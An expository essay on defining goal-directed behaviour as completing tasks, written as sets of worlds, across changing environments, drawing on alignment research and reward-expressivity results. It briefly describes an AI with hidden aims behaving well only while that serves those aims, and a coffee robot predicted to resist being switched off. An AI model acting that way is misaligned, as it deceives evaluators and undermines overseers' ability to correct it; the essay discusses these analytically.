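# Defining goal-directed behaviour by the tasks a system completes

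## What does a definition of goal-directed behaviour have to explain?

Behaviour is goal-directed when it aims at some outcome, as when a mouse runs through a maze to reach cheese, a chess program plays to win, or a person walks to the shop for milk. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists all attribute goals to the things they study, mostly because a goal helps to explain what a system has done and predict what it will do next. They disagree about what a goal is and how to tell whether a system has one. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found that there was still no established method for attributing goals reliably. One family of definitions attributes goals according to which tasks a system completes and whether it keeps completing them when its surroundings change.

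An example from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, shows why a definition of goal-directed behaviour has to consider what a system does when its surroundings change. In his 2018 essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah imagines two players of noughts and crosses. One uses minimax search, which takes the rules and the current board, works through every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. If the table holds the minimax moves, the two play identically, and an observer couldn't tell them apart by watching their matches.

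If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching player scores the finished games by the new rule and still plays perfectly. The table doesn't contain the rules, so the player using it keeps making the old moves and loses to any reasonably competent opponent. Shah's intuition is that only the searching player looks as if it is trying to win.

The thousand matches under the old rule fit "trying to win" and "following the table" equally well. Another thousand under that rule wouldn't help, because the two descriptions predict different play only in games under a different rule, which nobody has played yet.

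It does matter which goal is in question, though. The table player fails at winning by whatever rule is in force. It doesn't fail at getting three in a row, and against an opponent who has stopped blocking lines it probably gets them more often than before. And a searching player with the old scoring rule fixed in its code would make the same mistake as the table, search and all. So the example is no proof that search gives a system goals and tables don't. (Shah himself thinks search is neither necessary nor sufficient: a program could search for the action that comes first under the letter A.)

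### Policies, environments and worlds

A *policy* is a rule that gives the system's next action for every history of observations and actions. For example, "Take the centre if it is free, otherwise a free corner, otherwise anything" is a policy for noughts and crosses. A system can have a policy even if the rule isn't written down anywhere, including inside the system. The definition also covers systems that react only to the present moment, as *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out, because their rules simply ignore the earlier history.

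The *environment* is everything outside the system that, together with the policy, determines what happens or how likely each outcome is. For a noughts-and-crosses player, that means the opponent, the starting board and the rule that decides who wins. Reversing that rule therefore gives both of Shah's players a new environment but leaves their policies unchanged. The searching player observes the rules, so its policy already specified how to play the reversed game, although no earlier match had used that part of the policy.

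A *world* is one complete way things could go, including the environment and the starting point. In noughts and crosses, a world includes the opponent, the winning rule and every mark from first to last. The moves alone don't determine whether the player has succeeded, because the same nine marks in the same order can be a win under one rule and a loss under another.

### Behaviour or mechanism

A *behavioural* definition of goal-directedness depends only on what a system does or would do, while a *mechanistic* one depends on how the system works inside. Mark Xu's 2021 post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* explains the difference with an analogy from the theory of computation. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between internal states. In a deterministic automaton each symbol leads to exactly one next state, while in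 a nondeterministic one there may be several. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent with the same inputs and outputs, though the equivalent usually needs exponentially more states. An observer therefore can't tell from inputs and outputs alone which kind of machine is producing them. Xu would call a machine nondeterministic in the behavioural sense if that is the simpler description of its inputs and outputs, and in the mechanistic sense if its internal transitions are nondeterministic, so a machine can meet one definition without meeting the other. On his mechanistic account of goals, a system is goal-directed roughly when an observer can divide it into a goal and a process that optimises for that goal.

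If Shah's table player were given a second table for the reversed game, it would play perfectly under both rules. A behavioural definition that considers only those two environments would have to rate the players alike, while a mechanistic definition could still distinguish them. This may be a defect of the behavioural approach. Xu gives the example of a program that solves mazes either by systematic search or with a collection of good rules of thumb. Adam Shimi, a researcher who wrote a lot about this question in 2020 and 2021, replied in the comments that two such programs would behave the same in the mazes where they had been tested but differently elsewhere, and that if they behaved the same in every possible situation, the internal difference would be irrelevant. That seems right if the aim is to predict what a system will do. But it is less helpful to someone who has to judge a system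 from a few tests, which may not reveal how it behaves elsewhere.

Arghal and colleagues argue that a system with hidden aims might behave well for as long as good behaviour served those aims, so an evaluator who only watches its behaviour could miss them. A behavioural definition already covers this case, because it also counts what the system would do once good behaviour stopped serving its aims. But an evaluator can't test every such situation, and evidence from inside the system might stand in for the missing tests.

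That evidence has problems too. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, stress that different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The result covers only raw weights and toy data, and they acknowledge that their choice of classifier may have caused the failure. Arghal and colleagues had more success with a language model's activations, the values it computes as it runs. They used these to recover a rough map of where the model was and where it was meant to be going, but they knew in advance which goal to look for.

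Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Nothing inside the mouse needs to represent cheese. It counts as a cheese-seeker partly because the yellow things in its maze are cheese. A definition in terms of worlds can accommodate this mouse because worlds include the maze.

### Four tests

Anyone can define a word as they like, so a definition of goal-directedness needs something to constrain it. Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed the literature and collected what other writers expected of goal-directedness. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* reproduces a version of their list with five expectations: the space of possible goals should be restricted; calling a system goal-directed should help to explain and predict it; the system should adapt when its environment changes; it should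 take account of long-term consequences; and the more goal-directed it is, the more efficiently it should achieve its goal. Shimi added that the literature agrees on these points, but that he and his co-authors weren't claiming that each one is necessary.

Xu drops long-term thinking from his mechanistic list, arguing that a far-sighted system may be more dangerous than a short-sighted one without being more goal-directed; the two might differ internally only in one number that sets how much later rewards count. Dropping long-term thinking seems reasonable in a general definition, since a person who swats at a wasp has a goal, though a very short-term one. The rest of the list, together with a point Shimi had made earlier about failure, amounts to four tests.

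A definition of goal-directed behaviour has to allow for failure. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently loses to its successor AlphaZero, but Shimi's 2020 post *Focus* says that it is still trying to win, and that a poor human player seems no less goal-directed than a good one. If someone plays badly enough, though, it becomes unclear whether they are trying at all. To separate trying from succeeding, Shimi proposed treating a goal as a set of states, giving a reward of 1 in those states and 0 everywhere else, and collecting all the policies that reinforcement learning (training by reward) could produce, including partly trained ones. A system is then focused on the goal to the extent that its policy is close to one of these. Shimi also pointed out a problem with this definition. If untrained policies count, the collection contains every policy, so every system is perfectly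 focused on every goal.

Arghal and colleagues make the same point about failure as a problem of measurement, since a system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it. One remedy, which Rajcic and Søgaard credit to Everitt and colleagues, is to measure the system's abilities separately, work out the best it could do with them, and compare that with what it actually does.

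The problem with Shimi's measure is one example of how a definition can end up applying to everything. Shah raised this objection to the idea that goal-directed systems are those that maximise expected utility, meaning the average value of some numerical score over the possible outcomes. Any behaviour maximises some score. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximises a score that gives full marks for exactly those twitches and nothing for anything else. Since not all behaviour is goal-directed, maximising some score can't be what makes a system goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* argues that Shah overlooked an important connection between the two ideas, but accepts this reasoning as sound. Shah wanted "human well-being"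 to count as a goal and "the particular policy" of some system not to, but he admitted that he had no theory of where to draw the line. A definition by tasks has the same problem, because someone can always define a task as whatever a given stone happens to do.

Goals that no action can affect cause a similar problem. Rajcic and Søgaard put their mouse in a maze without cheese, where every route is equally good and random wandering looks the same as a determined search. Then they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They are criticising a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is goal-directed to the extent that its choices can be predicted by assuming it is optimising for the goal. That measure gives every mouse in the cheeseless maze a score of zero, which they find unsatisfying because zero is also the highest score available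 there. The score seems fair for that one maze, and the searching mouse and the wandering mouse will behave differently in a maze with cheese.

A definition should also allow for degrees of goal-directedness. *General agents contain world models* defines a perfect agent first and then a bounded one, because real agents are rarely optimal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, places simple physical systems, organisms and AI on one continuum. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Chiappetta and Mahari's scheme, which grades AI systems in levels. At the lowest level a system only reacts, at the next it can restate a goal but is easily diverted, and at the one above that it keeps to the goal within a single context. Such levels suit a regulator who needs a threshold, but they are less useful for deciding whether one mouse is twice as goal-directed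 as another, a question that may not have an answer.

Shah's players illustrate the last test. Attributing a goal to a system means predicting what it will do in circumstances that haven't arisen yet. Shah's other example is a robot that fetches coffee. If it really has that goal, we can predict that it will resist being switched off, even though nobody has ever tried to switch it off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off.

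Arghal and colleagues ran a modest test of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, which had to move through small grids of walls and open squares to reach a goal square. They rotated the grids, reflected them, and swapped start and finish, but none of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. They then added a key to some of the grids, with no door for it to open. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. Describing the model as heading for the goal square predicts most of what it did, but not its moves towards the key.

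Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such tests can, in general, identify exactly what a system's goal is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and every experiment that distinguishes two candidate goals leaves others undistinguished. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness is never an objective measurement and describes only how well a formal model fits a system. A definition that always names its task is compatible with much of this argument, because it scores the mouse separately on getting "this piece of cheese" and "any cheese", and the mouse may do well on both.

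### The proposal

A task is the set of worlds in which a particular thing gets done. A system is goal-directed towards a task to the degree that its policy brings about worlds in that set when the environment changes.

No single text seems to state all of this. Shah emphasises new circumstances, and *Focus* already treats a goal as a set, though a set of states rather than whole worlds. A comment by Collman under that post comes closest to combining these ideas. He didn't want a system that only ever fetches bananas to count as fully focused on "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess", so he suggested letting the goal states vary with the environment and checking the system in many environments. For example, if the banana-fetcher is in a room with no bananas and a chessboard one move from checkmate, and it ignores the board, then it was never directed at the either-or goal.

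Room for failure looks like the hardest of the four tests for this proposal, because the proposal counts completed tasks. If AlphaZero is the only opponent, AlphaGo hardly ever completes the task of winning, so it scores close to zero. Against a wide range of opponents, it wins most of its games and scores well, but somebody has to choose that range.

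## How can a task be written as a set of worlds?

Before anyone can pick out the worlds in which a task gets done, they need an inventory of the worlds that could come about. Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2020, supply one. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as a set *A* of options for an agent, a set *E* of possible environments, and a function that takes each option *a* and environment *e* to a world *a·e* in a set *W*. A small frame fits in a table. Their example is a driver choosing between a seaside road and a highway:

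| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | late, no view | on time, no view | on time, good view |
| Highway | on time, no view | on time, no view | on time, no view |

Each of the six cells is a world. (In the original table the cells hold numbers for how much the driver likes each outcome, but the theory doesn't need them.)

A task is a subset *T* of *W*, and an option *a* completes the task in an environment *e* if *a·e* belongs to *T*. "Arrive on time" contains five of the six worlds, while "arrive on time with a good view" contains only one. The highway completes the first task in any weather, so Garrabrant would call that task "ensurable". In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he uses subsets of *W* to stand for properties of the world, such as the existence of woolly mammoths, and deliberately leaves aside what the agent wants and what it actually does. Reading a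 subset as a task therefore adds something to the theory, but only a little, since somebody might want to bring about almost any property of the world.

An option can also be a rule for choosing an action. If the driver can look out of the window before she sets off, she can follow a rule such as "seaside road if it's sunny, otherwise the highway". With two roads and three kinds of weather there are eight such rules, so the table grows to eight rows. These rules are called policies, and from here on each row of a frame is a policy.

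Writing a task as a set of worlds also requires choosing how much detail each world includes. Garrabrant and his co-authors give the example of a set with one world where Amy has a sandwich for lunch and another where she has spaghetti, which leaves out the colour of her socks. "Wear red socks" isn't a task over that set, because the sandwich world would have to be both inside the task and outside it. A finer set of worlds that includes sock colour solves this, and the old tasks can still be expressed in it. "Have a sandwich" becomes the set of all the finer worlds where Amy has a sandwich, regardless of her sock colour.

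### Reaching, keeping and avoiding

Most everyday tasks involve reaching, keeping, or avoiding some state of affairs. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* sorts goals by when they have to hold. An achievement goal has to be true in the final state, a transient goal at some point along the way, and a maintenance goal in every state the agent passes through.

If we ignore everything else in the world, a lamp that is either on or off at each of three moments has eight possible histories. "On at the end" is an achievement goal and contains four of them. "On at some point" is a transient goal and contains seven, all except the history in which the lamp stays off. "On throughout" is a maintenance goal and contains one. "Never on" is also a maintenance goal, because avoiding having the lamp on means keeping it off. It contains only the history that "on at some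 point" excludes.

Ordinary set operations combine tasks. "And" keeps the worlds that two tasks share, "or" includes the worlds in either task, and "not" includes every world outside a task. The task "switch the lamp on at some point, but leave it off at the end" contains three histories.

Experimenters already define success in this way, usually without mentioning sets. When Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate their grids, a run succeeded if it ended on the goal square, and a run that hadn't reached the goal stopped after a fixed number of steps. The time limit is part of the task, because some failed runs might have succeeded with the same policy and a longer limit.

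Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues give a more explicit engineering version in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*. They define a problem by its starting state, the states to reach and the states to avoid. A task is done once the world's history contains a path that reaches all the goal states and none of the states to avoid. They also question the distinction between reaching a state and maintaining it. Nothing physical can detect a state that lasts for no time, so even an achievement goal has to hold briefly, and a maintenance goal is the same kind of goal with a longer duration.

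The paper's worked example is a vehicle on a frictionless surface. It starts at position 2 with 10 joules of energy and has to get past position 10 in under 5 seconds with some energy left. In the paper's calculations, full power gets it there in 2.863 seconds, although the energy runs out after 1 second and the vehicle coasts the rest of the way. Using 0.15 joules per second takes 9.865 seconds and leaves 8.52 joules. The paper presents these as the fastest solution and an energy-saving one, but by its own definition neither world is in the set, because the first vehicle has no energy left and the second is late. At a steady 2.25 joules per second, the vehicle would complete the task in about 4 seconds with about 1 joule left. Checking whether a world belongs to a set is mechanical and helps catch such errors.

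An aircraft engineer can change the wind speed in a simulation and know what that change means for the task of flying. Thórisson and his co-authors argue that AI researchers have nothing similar, and so can't compare results from different tasks. They call for a general theory of tasks, which is much more than a definition. The theory would let people compare tasks, break them into parts, build new ones, describe them at different levels of abstraction, measure their complexity, and estimate the time and energy they need. Sets of worlds help people break tasks up and put them together, but don't measure how similar two tasks are or how hard a task is.

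### Goals that vary with the environment

Adam Shimi's *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* defines a goal slightly differently, as a function that takes each environment to the set of states to reach in that environment. Collman had asked for this change when he objected to the banana-fetcher. For "get to the cheese", the function takes each maze to the square where the cheese is.

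Shimi's goals are a special case of tasks, provided that each world records its environment. Such a goal is a function *g* that assigns a set of states *g(e)* to each environment *e*. The matching task is the set of all worlds *w* that pass through at least one state in *g(e)*, where *e* is the environment recorded in *w*. If worlds recorded only the mouse's path, this construction would fail, because the same path could reach the goal in one environment and miss it in another.

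Whether every task fits Shimi's form depends on how much information a state contains. "Never touch the lava" can't be expressed as reaching a particular square. But if each state also includes the time and whether the mouse has touched lava so far, the task becomes "reach a state at closing time in which the mouse has not touched lava". Shimi calls the form limited but wide enough to capture many intuitive goals.

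He also requires the shortest program that computes the goal to be shorter than the shortest program that computes the system's behaviour, a restriction that plain subsets don't have. This is meant to exclude a goal that consists of running the system and recording the states it ends up in, since a program for that goal would normally have to include the system. In the same post he also scores how reliably a system reaches its goal across environments, but this score isn't part of the goal's definition.

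### A task that no Markov reward expresses

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually specify a task with a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. The system learns to maximise the total, normally with later rewards discounted. The "reward hypothesis" is that maximising this total is enough to capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis for Markov rewards, which can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

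They separate the question of what a task is from the question of how to convey it, and allow three answers to the first:

- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable;
- an order over policies, so that a designer can mark some as excellent, some as passable and some as terrible, and leave the rest unranked;
- an order over trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

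For each kind, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each state.

Suppose a robot moves back and forth between a left room and a right room. Each room has a red button and a blue button, and the robot presses one of them on every visit. The task is to press one colour in the left room and the other in the right. Two policies are acceptable: pressing red in the left room and blue in the right, or blue in the left and red in the right. The two policies that press the same colour in both rooms are not acceptable.

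Let the rewards be *L*(red) and *L*(blue) in the left room and *R*(red) and *R*(blue) in the right, with each step's reward counting *γ* times as much as the one before, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. A robot that starts on the left and presses red there and blue on the right collects *L*(red) + *γR*(blue) + *γ*²*L*(red) + *γ*³*R*(blue) and so on, which adds up to

*V*(red, blue) = [*L*(red) + *γR*(blue)] / (1 − *γ*²).

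The other three policies have totals of the same form. Adding up the two acceptable policies gives

*V*(red, blue) + *V*(blue, red) = [*L*(red) + *L*(blue) + *γR*(red) + *γR*(blue)] / (1 − *γ*²).

*V*(red, red) and *V*(blue, blue) add up to the same total as *V*(red, blue) and *V*(blue, red). If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair would have a larger total, so no choice of the four rewards can produce that ranking. Raising the reward for red on the left, for example, helps the all-red policy as much as it helps the acceptable policy that chooses red there.

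The task is easy to write as a set of worlds. The set contains the histories in which every press on the left has one colour and every press on the right has the other. Another of Abel and colleagues' examples, "always move in the same direction" on a grid, is also easy to write this way. Four policies complete that task, one for each direction, but no Markov reward makes those four better than all the rest.

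This result depends on what the robot's state includes. If the state also recorded the last colour pressed, a reward of 1 for every change of colour would be enough. Abel and colleagues don't allow this everywhere, partly because rewards that depend on the whole history are hard to learn from, as the number of possible histories grows so fast. Another remedy is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards can characterise it. For the robot, one reward could count red presses and another blue presses, with both totals required to be above zero.

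Tasks that no reward function can express also turn up when tasks are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, using small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists.

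Sets of acceptable policies can express one distinction that sets of worlds can't. Abel and colleagues describe two policies that differ only in a state the system never enters. A designer may accept one and reject the other, but both produce the same world, so no set of worlds separates them. Treating them alike seems harmless, or even right, when there is only one environment. If we add an environment that starts in that state, the policies produce different worlds there.

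Tasks that span several environments are also harder to express as rewards. Abel and colleagues prove that even if a Markov reward can express a task in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found a class of such tasks, which they call modal because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The system needn't ever go back, as long as it could. In a single maze, a designer can work out which squares have a way back and penalise the others. The same penalties would be wrong in a different maze, and Skalse and Abate prove that, trivial cases aside, no ordinary reward function works for every maze.

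A set of worlds can also express a modal task, which depends on what could happen, such as always keeping a way back to the start of a maze. A history contains only what happened, but a world here also includes its environment, and the maze's layout determines which squares have a way back. The task is therefore the set of worlds in which the start was reachable, in that world's maze, from every square visited.

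### What a plain set leaves out

A set of worlds separates success from failure but can't rank one failure above another. Abel and colleagues use a small grid with a goal square and a fire to explain why they want orders as well as sets. If the task is to reach the goal, walking into the fire and standing still forever count as equally bad, because neither reaches it. An order over trajectories can rank standing still above walking into the fire. In their framework, a set of worlds is the simplest such order, with two ranks.

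Using more sets of worlds can rank outcomes more finely. Thórisson and colleagues suggest giving a system several tasks at once, such as arriving before time 2 and arriving before time 1, and asking it to complete as many as possible. An arrival before time 1 then completes both tasks, an arrival between times 1 and 2 completes one, and a later arrival completes none. But counting completed tasks gives each task equal weight, which nobody may have intended. A coin-toss between arriving before time 1 and not arriving at all scores the same on average as a certain arrival between times 1 and 2. Anyone who doesn't want that has to weight the tasks differently, which is close to specifying a utility function.

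A set of worlds can contain one fixed compromise between aims, such as arriving on time with a litre of fuel left, but it can't represent the judgement that ten minutes are worth half a litre. Rewards express this kind of trade-off well. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express a combination of several rewards only if the combination is a weighted sum, which sets a fixed rate of exchange between them. Apart from degenerate cases, it can't express "do as well as possible on whichever aim is going worst", or "meet as many of these minimum standards as you can".

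Resource use is also hard to express as a set of worlds. The textbook's fourth kind of goal, the resource goal, is to use as little of something as possible. Whether a world meets that goal depends on what else the system could have done, so it can't be judged from that world alone. The usual solution is to set a budget, and Thórisson and colleagues think that every realistic task should have an energy budget and a deadline. But a system that uses half its budget then counts as doing no better than one that uses nearly all of it.

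Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the word "task" in a narrower sense, in which a goal is a task only if no series of policies fulfils it better and better by using more and more effort. A goal defined only as a set of worlds may not qualify if the system tries to make completion as probable as it can. Although a finished task can't become more finished, there may always be more the system can do to raise the probability that it is finished. A robot that has filled a bucket could check the level again, then post a guard on the bucket, then add a second guard in case the first fails. A limit on effort would stop this, and so would a target like "complete the task with 95% probability".

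That brings in probability, which the basic setting also lacks, since it assigns a single world to each policy and environment. One fix is to make chance outcomes part of the environment, so that "sunny, and the tyre bursts" and "sunny, and the tyre holds" are different environments, each with a weight. Another is to leave the outcome in each environment uncertain and add up the probabilities of all the worlds in *T*, as in *General agents contain world models*, which scores a policy by the total probability of the trajectories that satisfy the goal. The two methods give the same answer if the weights match the probabilities.

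Adding up probabilities also captures some kinds of caution. Skalse and Abate mention someone who would rather have a guaranteed reward of 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. If the task is "get at least 5", the safe choice completes it every time and the gamble half the time.

A set of worlds can't capture aims that concern the probabilities themselves. Suppose someone playing rock-paper-scissors wants to play each move with a probability of one third, for its own sake. For any set of worlds, this random policy's chance of landing in the set is the average of the chances for always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors. At least one of those three policies therefore does at least as well, so no set makes random play the uniquely best way to complete the task.

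Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose an account that does cover such aims. In their account, each policy gives a probability distribution over experiences, which are sequences of actions and observations. A goal is a preference order over these distributions. A *telic state* (from the Greek *telos*, end or purpose) is a class of distributions that the goal ranks as equally good. The rock-paper-scissors player's favourite telic state contains the distributions in which each move has a probability of one third.

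The paper gives the example of six routes from your home to the park. If you only want to get to the park, all six belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, they split into two telic states, one for the routes that pass the café and one for the routes that don't. On this account, learning means changing one's policy so that the experiences it produces become statistically closer to a desirable telic state.

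A task in the plain sense is a special case of this scheme, at least where the system can observe whether it has succeeded. All distributions with the same probability of completing *T* form one telic state, and the states are ordered from certain failure to certain success. The system must be able to observe success because telic states don't distinguish between worlds that give a mouse the same experience, even if one contains cheese and the other a convincing imitation. A task defined as a set of worlds can include one and exclude the other. Amir and colleagues also hold the agent's model of its environment fixed, so their framework would need extending to describe what happens when the environment changes. They predict that agents built on telic states would learn long sequential tasks faster than ordinary reward learners. This is so far only a prediction, though a goal that refers to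 whole sequences does seem better suited to such tasks.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects more fundamentally to treating goals as ways of scoring or sorting worlds. In *On Goal-Models*, a post from February 2026, he proposes that a goal is the same type of thing as a world-model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be rather than how the agent thinks it is. He calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they give a number to every possible world, but usually based on a few simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. He calls goal-models "local but deep". An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a rich idea of how the parts should fit together, and can tell which change would bring the building closer to it. Asking her to score every conceivable cathedral, or to choose between a 30% chance of one and a 40% chance of another,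 seems to miss what matters about her goal.

Much of this also applies to sets of worlds. The cathedral task has a boundary, but the architect couldn't draw it, and it wouldn't help her decide where to put the next stone. Ngo admits that the idea is still unformed and he doesn't really know what a world-model is. He also thinks steering by an ideal makes most sense when the agent is already fairly near it. A school pupil who wants to run a large company is still far from that ideal, and first has to choose between plans by how likely they are to work.

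One reply under the post compares the issue to a distinction in the philosophy of language. "Morning star" and "evening star" pick out the same planet by different descriptions. Similarly, a goal-model is one particular way of picking out what an agent is after, while a utility function gives only the results. A set of worlds also gives only the results, which is a reason to prefer it for a behavioural definition. Suppose one architect works from a vision and another from a checklist. If they would build equally acceptable cathedrals on every site and with every budget, they complete the same task equally well. If the stone runs out and only the first can think of a way to finish in brick, their worlds differ in that environment, and the set can be used to tell them apart.

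## When does completing a task in changing environments count as goal-directed behaviour?

The strictest criterion is that the system completes the task in every environment under consideration. Garrabrant calls a task *T* *ensurable* if the agent has an option *a* such that *a·e* belongs to *T* for every environment *e*. The same option has to work in every environment, so having a different option for each one isn't enough.

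Suppose the driver choosing between the seaside road and the highway wants to arrive on time and, if it's sunny, to have a good view on the way. The seaside road makes her late in the rain and the highway has no view, so neither road ensures the task, even though one of them would complete it in any given weather. If she can check the weather first, the rule "seaside road if it's sunny, otherwise the highway" always completes the task. Observing its environment can therefore let a system ensure tasks that it couldn't otherwise.

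Ensurability only concerns the options a system has. A driver who could guarantee a punctual arrival may still take the seaside road in the rain, which doesn't guarantee it. For a system to be strictly directed at *T*, its own policy *π* has to be one of the options that ensure *T*. But a system can also meet this condition for a task it can't fail. If both roads lead to the same town, the driver eventually gets there whichever she takes, so her arrival is no evidence that the town was her goal.

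### One plan for every starting point

The strict form closely resembles a definition from robot planning. According to Belle's *Analyzing Generalized Planning Under Nondeterminism*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque defined a plan with loops as correct if it finishes with the goal achieved from every starting situation that the robot considers possible.

Belle's running example is a robot that has to fell a tree. The robot knows that the tree is between 1 and 10 units thick, each chop removes one unit, and a sensor detects whether the tree is still standing. The plan "chop three times" works on a tree of three units but fails on a tree of four. The plan "chop for as long as the tree is standing, then stop" works on every tree in the range. Both plans produce three chops on a three-unit tree, so the robot's behaviour there doesn't distinguish them, just as games under the old rule didn't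 distinguish Shah's two noughts-and-crosses players.

Levesque assumed that actions always have their intended effect. Belle drops this assumption by letting each chop fail with a probability of 10%. If Levesque's condition is applied unchanged, it requires only that at least one possible run from each starting situation ends with the tree on the ground. "Chop three times" would pass this test on a three-unit tree, although it leaves the tree standing about 27% of the time. Belle therefore checks separately whether the plan can always still finish and whether the goal holds whenever it finishes. The plan with the loop meets both conditions, even though no fixed number of chops is sure to be enough.

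Belle also describes a version with weights. For example, the tree might be wooden and one unit thick (weight 0.4), wooden and two units thick (weight 0.4), or metal (weight 0.2). Chopping has no effect on metal, so the plan with the loop fells the tree in worlds with a total weight of 0.8. The plan therefore satisfies any requirement up to 0.8.

*Formalizing Properties of Agents* (Goodwin, 1993) comes closer to a full definition in terms of worlds. Goodwin defines a simple task by an environment, a set of possible starting states and a set of "chronicles", or histories, that count as accomplishing it. An agent is *successful* if it accomplishes the task from every possible starting state. Goodwin judges success only by observable behaviour, so he accepts "go outside and open your umbrella if it's raining" as a task but rejects "go outside and see if it's raining", because an observer can't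 tell what the agent found out.

He treats chance as part of the starting state, as if the result of every coin toss were fixed in advance but hidden from the agent. Two agents can then face exactly the same random outcomes.

Goodwin's graded version weights an agent's performance from each start by the probability of that start. He was defining a vocabulary for people who build robots and software, rather than asking whether a system has a goal, and his measure doesn't deduct anything for tasks that are easy to complete by accident. But he describes tasks for which such a deduction matters. Getting the sun to rise tomorrow is an "inevitable" task, which every agent completes. Watering the lawn while it's raining is a "default" task, which an agent completes by doing nothing, though it could still fail by holding a large umbrella over the grass.

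### A graded score

A mouse that finds the cheese in 999 mazes out of 1,000 fails the strict test, as does a mouse that never moves. To separate them, we can measure the share of environments in which a policy completes the task and subtract the share in which a random policy would complete it:

*G*(*π*, *T*) = Σ *w*(*e*) · [*π·e* ∈ *T*] − *chance*.

*w*(*e*) is the weight of environment *e*, and the weights add up to 1. The square bracket equals 1 if the policy completes the task in that environment and 0 if it doesn't. *Chance* is the weighted share for a policy that picks each action at random. Every policy scores zero on an inevitable task, because a random policy also completes it every time.

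The formula combines Goodwin's weighting with an idea from Shimi's *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, which defines a "generalization factor" for each goal a system might have. This factor is an average over every environment and starting state from which the goal is reachable. Each case scores 1 if the system reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, minus a number for how trivial the goal is there. A separate efficiency factor compares the number of steps the system takes with the number an optimal policy would take, so a slow system that always reaches the goal has a high generalization factor and a low efficiency factor.

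### Food in a corridor

A small example shows how the score behaves. A corridor of five cells has food in its leftmost or rightmost cell. A robot starts in any cell and makes six moves. Each move is left, right or stay, and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it is. The robot completes the task if it is on the food after the sixth move. The five starts and two food positions make ten environments, all with equal weight.

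A random policy completes the task in 2 of the 10 on average. A robot that moves at random is as likely to get from one cell to another in six moves as to get back in six. If the food is on the right, the chances of reaching it from the five starts therefore add up to the chance that a robot starting on the right ends up in one of the five cells, which is 1. The chances also add up to 1 if the food is on the left, so the average total is 2.

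We can add ten more environments that are the same except that the left and right controls are swapped. The table shows the number of environments in which each policy completes the task, first when the task is to be on the food and then when it is to be at the right-hand end.

| Policy | On the food, normal controls (of 10) | On the food, normal and swapped (of 20) | Right-hand end, normal controls (of 10) | Right-hand end, normal and swapped (of 20) |
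|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps right, then stay | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Always right | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Go towards the food, then stay | 10 | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Go towards the food, correcting for swapped controls | 10 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Chance | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

With normal controls, "two steps right, then stay" scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for being on the food, "always right" scores 0.3, and "go towards the food" scores 0.8, the maximum for this task. Swapping the controls halves the score of "go towards the food" to 0.4, because every press meant to move the robot towards the food moves it away. The robot completes the task only in the two swapped environments where it starts on the food and never has to move.

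The correcting policy bases its later moves on the result of the first. If the robot presses "right" and either goes left or bumps into the left-hand wall, it uses the opposite buttons from then on. The robot reaches the food by the fifth move even from the worst starting cells, so the policy still scores 0.8 across all twenty environments.

"Always right" does much better if the task is to be at the right-hand end. With normal controls, it completes this task in all ten environments, including the five with food on the left. It scores 0.8 on this task, compared with 0.3 on the task of being on the food. Shimi tentatively suggests calling a goal the system's main one if its generalization factor is about twice that of the runner-up. If we apply that standard to the score used here instead of his factor, the policy is directed at the right-hand end.

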